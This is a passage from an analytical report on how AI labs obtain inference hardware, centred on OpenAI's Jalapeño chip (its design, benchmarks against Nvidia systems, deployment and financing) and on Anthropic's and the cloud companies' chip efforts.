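| AMD and Taalas, 2026, price undisclosed | No, chipmaker | Yes, once completed | Yes |
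| Meta and FuriosaAI | Yes | No, FuriosaAI refused | Yes |
| Meta and Rivos | Yes | Yes, according to press reports | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Cerebras | Yes | No, early interest only | Doubtful, chip for training and inference |

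## What AI labs did instead: their own chips and supply deals

An AI lab can get inference capacity without buying a chip company by designing a chip with an experienced partner, renting a cloud company's in-house chips, or signing a long contract with a chipmaker. OpenAI designs its own chip and buys from several chipmakers, while Anthropic rents cloud companies' chips and has started to plan one of its own.

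| Arrangement | Who controls the design | Who bears the risk | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chip with a design partner | The lab | The lab and whoever finances production | Three years or more from first hiring to volume production, in OpenAI's case |
| A cloud company's in-house chip | The cloud company | The cloud company for development, the lab for adapting its software and filling the capacity it reserves | As soon as the cloud company has room |
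| Supply contract with a chipmaker | The chipmaker | The chipmaker for development, the lab for using what it has promised to buy | Deliveries in stages, often over several years |

### How OpenAI came to design Jalapeño

OpenAI talked to startups before it settled on a chip of its own, Jalapeño. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, told Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted to lower the cost of inference and had been speaking to many startups before they approached him. The forecast had given the same motive. The talks may not have been about acquisitions, although OpenAI's early interest in Cerebras suggests that some were.

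*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, is the most detailed outside account. It dates the first hiring and design work to mid-2024, a few months before the forecast's deadline, and the tape-out to November 2025. The design was therefore nearly finished when OpenAI announced its partnership with Broadcom on 13 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The two companies had signed a term sheet, a preliminary agreement, to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. Data-centre deals commonly measure size by electrical power, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

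OpenAI unveiled the chip on 24 June 2026. According to its announcement (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into a physical design that a factory could make and supplied the networking chips, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the circuit boards and racks. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, manufactures the chip.

OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes that no comparable chip has been developed faster. Tape-out in November 2025 would mean that design began in February 2025. But the press was already reporting OpenAI's work with Broadcom on an inference chip in October 2024, so the nine months must leave out a good deal of preparation. For a lab deciding whether to start from nothing, the sixteen months that Shan and colleagues count from the first hire are a better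 guide.

Even sixteen months weakens the case for an acquisition, since the best reason to buy a chip startup in 2023 was to save time. MatX, founded a year before OpenAI's team began work, had still not reached tape-out in February 2026. A lab that bought MatX in 2024 might have got its chip later than OpenAI did. OpenAI says its own AI models sped up the work by helping to test design options and shrink the arithmetic circuits. If AI keeps reducing the time needed to design a chip, a startup's head start will be worth less to a buyer.

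### How the chip works

OpenAI presented the architecture in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. The design aims to move data as little as possible. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes 64 groups of processing cores, each with its own slice of the chip's memory. OpenAI places the model's parameters and the running record of each conversation so that each group mostly reads from the slice beside it. A separate network combines the groups' results. In a GPU, data passes through a more complicated memory system, which adds a delay to every step.

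GPUs hide those delays by working on large batches. Jalapeño has less delay to hide, so it should lose less efficiency when batches are small.

The chip also has a lot of memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. According to Tom's Hardware, it can read its 216 gigabytes of memory at 15.4 terabytes a second and perform up to 13.4 quadrillion operations a second in a four-bit format. That is about 870 operations for each byte it reads. The ratio for the Nvidia chip in the GB300, a Blackwell-generation system, is about 1,875, and decode would leave much of that extra arithmetic capacity idle.

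Jalapeño is still a general inference chip, because it handles both prefill (reading the input) and decode (writing the answer). Shan and colleagues explain why OpenAI didn't build separate hardware for each phase, as some designers prefer. The balance between the two phases shifts during the day and from one generation of models to the next, so with separate pools of chips, one pool can stand idle while requests queue for the other. The record of every conversation also has to move between the pools. Separate pools can still be cheaper where demand is large and predictable, but OpenAI accepted some inefficiency to get a chip that is less likely to become useless when its models change.

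### The August 2026 results

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives measurements for three openly available models. OpenAI tested the models on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, using about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request and no speculative decoding. It compared the results with those of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems.

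| Model | Compared with | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Time to complete a request, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 (1.9 times) | 1.03 s and 1.80 s (1.7 times faster) |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 (1.7 times) | 1.65 s and 5.99 s (3.6 times faster) |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 (1.5 times) | 1.56 s and 5.31 s (3.4 times faster) |

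The top figures in OpenAI's ranges, 1.9 times the work per watt and 3.6 times lower latency, come from different models. The work-per-watt advantage was smallest on Kimi K2.5, the largest model tested, although OpenAI says the advantage grew again on its own unreleased models.

OpenAI calculated work per watt from each chip's published power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying work per watt by these ratings gives the output of a single chip. At peak, one GB300 processes about 20% more DeepSeek tokens than one Jalapeño, and about 30% more Kimi tokens. Jalapeño's advantage at peak therefore comes from using half the power. Work per watt is the right thing for OpenAI to optimise because, according to Shan and colleagues, the company is short of data-centre power and not of money or floor space. But the cost of inference also depends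 on chip prices, which OpenAI has not included in the comparison.

The differences are much larger at high speed. The GB200 can give one GPT-OSS user 535 tokens a second, but only if it serves nobody else, and its output is then 427 tokens a second per kilowatt. At the same speed per user, Jalapeño produces 22,935 tokens a second per kilowatt, or 54 times as many. Few services need to run a GPU that way, so the ratio is a poor guide to average costs. It does suggest that OpenAI could offer very fast answers without the usual loss of efficiency, which matters for AI agents that take many steps one after another.

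Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models scored as well on a mathematics test as they do on Nvidia's chips. This is better evidence than a company's own chart, but OpenAI supplied the numbers, and SemiAnalysis did not run its full set of tests. SemiAnalysis also had no results from its benchmark of long, multi-turn conversations, which is closer to an AI agent's work and puts more strain on the system.

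A more serious objection is that Jalapeño should be compared with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell. Rubin uses the same new type of memory as Jalapeño and was already reaching its first customers in August. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño beat Rubin's published results in tokens per megawatt but was almost level with it in tokens per dollar. Rubin's results included speculative decoding, which they say cuts the cost of a token three- to fivefold. Jalapeño had yet to use it, so it may well become cheaper per token than Rubin. As of August, though, OpenAI had shown a clear power saving but only a likely cost saving.

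### Deployment and finance

OpenAI said in August that it planned to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026. The latest reports, from the start of December, still describe preparations. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips* describes talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre that OpenAI would lease from SB Energy, which SoftBank controls. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) adds that large-scale shipments will not start until late 2027. Shan and colleagues also expect most of the first year's production then.

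The SB Energy project would be large for a first chip. A pair of racks with 128 Jalapeños and their host computers needs about 160 kilowatts, so the project's 300 megawatts could power roughly 240,000 chips, not counting cooling and other overheads. The project would still be 3% of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI and Broadcom announced.

Paying for the chips has been harder than designing them. The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent* put the cost of the first phase at about $18 billion. Broadcom wanted a customer that was certain to pay, so it would finance this phase only if Microsoft committed to buying around 40% of the chips. Microsoft would then install the chips in its own data centres and rent them to OpenAI, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI's AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*. Sachin Katti, an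 OpenAI manager, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" in an internal message, but OpenAI carried on for strategic reasons.

Yicai's *博通计划为OpenAI定制芯片项目融资逾500亿美元* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion in outside financing for OpenAI's chips, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone among the possible lenders. SB Energy needs to borrow billions more to build its data centre, and Sina Finance reports that lenders were discussing an interest rate in the high teens. At 18%, the interest on each billion dollars would be $180 million a year, three times as much as at 6%. OpenAI would presumably pay the interest through its rent.

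Lenders have good reason to be wary of custom chips. If a company that rents Nvidia GPUs stops paying, the owner can rent them to someone else. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip depends on OpenAI's software, and OpenAI has no plans to offer it to other companies, so it might be worth little without OpenAI. OpenAI will therefore have to give Broadcom and the lenders some of the money it saves by not paying Nvidia's profit margin.

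### Anthropic's chip plan

Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. On 5 August 2026, three weeks before the story about its talks with MatX, it confirmed that it would develop a chip alongside its future models. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reported that the company was looking for processor designers and verification specialists, who check that a design will work as intended before a factory makes it. A job advertisement described simulations in which Claude could learn to do some of this checking.

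It is still unclear what Anthropic's chip will be used for. SiliconANGLE thinks it will probably be an inference chip like Jalapeño, although Anthropic's interest in MatX may point to a training chip. Anthropic has not yet chosen a manufacturer. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports talks with Samsung, which has a much smaller share of the contract manufacturing market than TSMC.

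If Anthropic started in August 2026 and matched OpenAI's pace, it would reach tape-out around the end of 2027 and have large numbers of chips about two years later. It may have started earlier, since rumours of the project go back to April. Either way, Anthropic will depend on other companies' chips for several years.

### Cloud companies' chips

Four of the largest technology companies have their own chips:

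- Google has the most established line, its TPUs, which includes chips for training and for inference. Shan and colleagues note that TPUs can lose efficiency on small batches, because their arithmetic units work on large blocks of numbers.
- Amazon's main AI chip is Trainium, which has the same weakness. Despite its name, it also runs finished models.
- Microsoft has a line called Maia. Shan and colleagues say the programme has not got off the ground, although Microsoft started years before OpenAI.
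- Meta continues to develop MTIA, and Broadcom designs custom chips for it. Shan and colleagues are just as dismissive of Meta's programme, which is rather harsh on a chip that began with recommendation models.

Years of work and a huge inference bill do not guarantee a competitive chip. A lab that rents chips from a cloud company leaves that risk to someone else, as Anthropic has done with Google and Amazon. Anthropic has no say over the final design and has to adapt its software to each chip, but it can move work between suppliers if one falls behind.

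In June 2026, Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone agreed to finance a $35 billion expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity using Broadcom's custom chips, according to The Standard's *Broadcom in talks to raise more than US60 bln in debt*. The money was expected to pay for one gigawatt. The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* reports that a backstop, a promise to cover lenders' losses, helped the safest part of the debt get an investment-grade rating, which lowered the interest. Broadcom was then seeking over $60 billion more in debt.

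### OpenAI's supply contracts

OpenAI signed its largest contracts with chipmakers shortly before it announced the Broadcom partnership. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Nvidia planned to provide systems with at least 10 gigawatts of capacity and to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. AMD agreed to supply another 6 gigawatts and gave OpenAI an option to buy a stake in AMD. If the contract raises AMD's share price, OpenAI profits from the option, which works like a discount on the chips. The Broadcom deal included no investment or shares, according to Fortune (2025).

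Under these announced plans, which may change, OpenAI's own chips would provide 10 of 26 gigawatts, or about 38%. OpenAI's supply contract with Cerebras adds to the 26-gigawatt total and gives OpenAI the startup's fast inference without a takeover.

### Why a lab with its own chip still buys others

Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training, so the company still relies heavily on Nvidia for that. Training and research used about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, so even a perfect inference chip could have replaced only the other half.

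OpenAI expects to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, so it also needs other chips to serve its current users. "We're going to need a lot of compute," Ho told Axios, and listed Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras alongside Jalapeño as sources.

Having several suppliers also protects OpenAI if Jalapeño has a serious fault or is delayed at TSMC. A lab that relied only on its own chip would then be unable to serve its customers. Having a working chip of its own also strengthens OpenAI's position in price negotiations with Nvidia. That could make Jalapeño worthwhile even if it never runs most of OpenAI's models, although nobody has published figures showing how large the effect is.

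More chips help a lab only if it has the space and power to run them. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that the company could ship "significantly more" chips but worried whether customers would install them on time. This constraint favours an efficient chip like Jalapeño, which does more work with the same power. It equally favours renting from Google or Amazon, which supply the data centre as well as the chips.

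Jalapeño will also become outdated quickly. By the time most of the first generation arrives in late 2027, Nvidia's Rubin will have been on the market for more than a year. OpenAI is already well into designing a second generation and has started on a third. It will have to keep paying for new designs to keep up with Nvidia, while a lab that buys its chips can switch to whichever supplier is ahead.
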